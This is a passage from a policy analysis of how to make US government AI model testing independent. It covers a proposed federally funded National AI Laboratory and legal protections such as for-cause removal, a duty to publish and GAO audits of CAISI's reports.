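The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory that Commerce would fund and an outside organization would run. It would be a federally funded research and development center, like NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. The AI laboratory's staff would not be federal employees, so it could hire faster and pay more than CAISI can.

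FAS describes a pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff that would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million, or about $186,000 per person including all expenses. An AI laboratory would probably cost more per person because industry salaries are high and computing for tests can cost millions of dollars a year.

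The laboratory would suit a divided system in that CAISI and BIS could both use its experts, who would evaluate models, develop standards and help decide which models or chips need export controls. Commerce would still make the decisions, and CAISI would oversee the laboratory.

Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to establish after the first announcement, so a laboratory that Commerce announced in January 2027 would open around the middle of 2028. CAISI would also need enough skilled staff of its own to judge the laboratory's work, and the laboratory would be trying to hire the same people.

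The White House could not directly dismiss the laboratory's director, because the outside organization would employ the director. But Commerce could give the laboratory less work, restrict publication in the contract or choose another operator when the contract ended. FAS acknowledges that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its own laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement. The contract would therefore need rules on publication.

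### Legal protections and what they would have prevented

Other federal agencies have protections that Congress could adapt for CAISI. Each would have affected only some of the events of 2026.

| Protection | Existing example | What it could have changed in 2026 | What it would not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, with removal only for cause | NTSB members | The White House would have needed a legal reason to remove Burns | Fall's resignation |
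| Publication without outside approval | Energy Information Administration | Officials could not have paused unclassified reports by withholding approval | Secrecy for classified results |
| Duty to publish | NTSB accident reports | CAISI would have had to release reports even under a cautious acting director | Companies refusing voluntary tests |
| Budget request sent straight to Congress | NTSB | Lawmakers would have seen what the testers themselves asked for | The House ceiling on H.R. 9363 |

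A fixed term alone does little to protect an official. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired her in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. Allowing removal only for cause gives an official more legal protection, but Trump still removed an NTSB member in 2025, and the member had to go to court.

The Constitution also limits such protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful enforcement agency from removal by the President. Protection for a CAISI director who only measured models might be easier to defend, because that director would have much less power. It would be harder to defend if the director's findings could stop a release, which is another drawback of making them binding.

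The right to publish without approval would probably have made the most difference. Under a 1977 law, the administrator of the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, does not need any other federal official's approval for the substance of its technical reports. A similar clause would have given CAISI's director a legal basis to refuse the June instruction, although a director who could be fired at will might not have dared to use it.

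A duty to publish is firmer than a right, because an official can quietly choose not to use a right. Congress could require CAISI to publish an unclassified summary within 30 days of finishing an evaluation and send any classified details to the intelligence committees. Anyone who blocked the summary would have to sign a written explanation to Congress, since officials could otherwise avoid the duty by classifying everything.

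While testing remains voluntary, a developer may refuse to let CAISI examine an unreleased model if CAISI has a duty to publish the results. That duty could apply immediately to open-weight models and only from release to others. Once a law made testing mandatory, developers could no longer refuse.

Sending budget requests directly to Congress would probably have changed the least. The NTSB must send Congress a copy of its request when it sends one to the White House, so lawmakers can see what the administration later cuts. But in 2026 CAISI's main supporters in Congress already knew it needed more money. An official request might have helped Obernolte choose a figure, since he told the committee that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed.

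None of these protections would have prevented the informal reporting line to the White House. To address it, Congress could require anyone outside CAISI who gives instructions about an evaluation to put them in writing and copy Commerce's inspector general. The President could still direct the Secretary, but there would be a written record.

Congress could go further and put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. That rule would probably permit a body that only tested models and reported the results, but the body's findings could not trigger a pause or bind the Secretary. The NSA and the companies might also be reluctant to share secrets with it.

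A less drastic option would leave the testers in Commerce and let GAO compare CAISI's original results with its published reports every year. An official who wanted to soften a finding would then know that auditors outside the President's control would see both versions.
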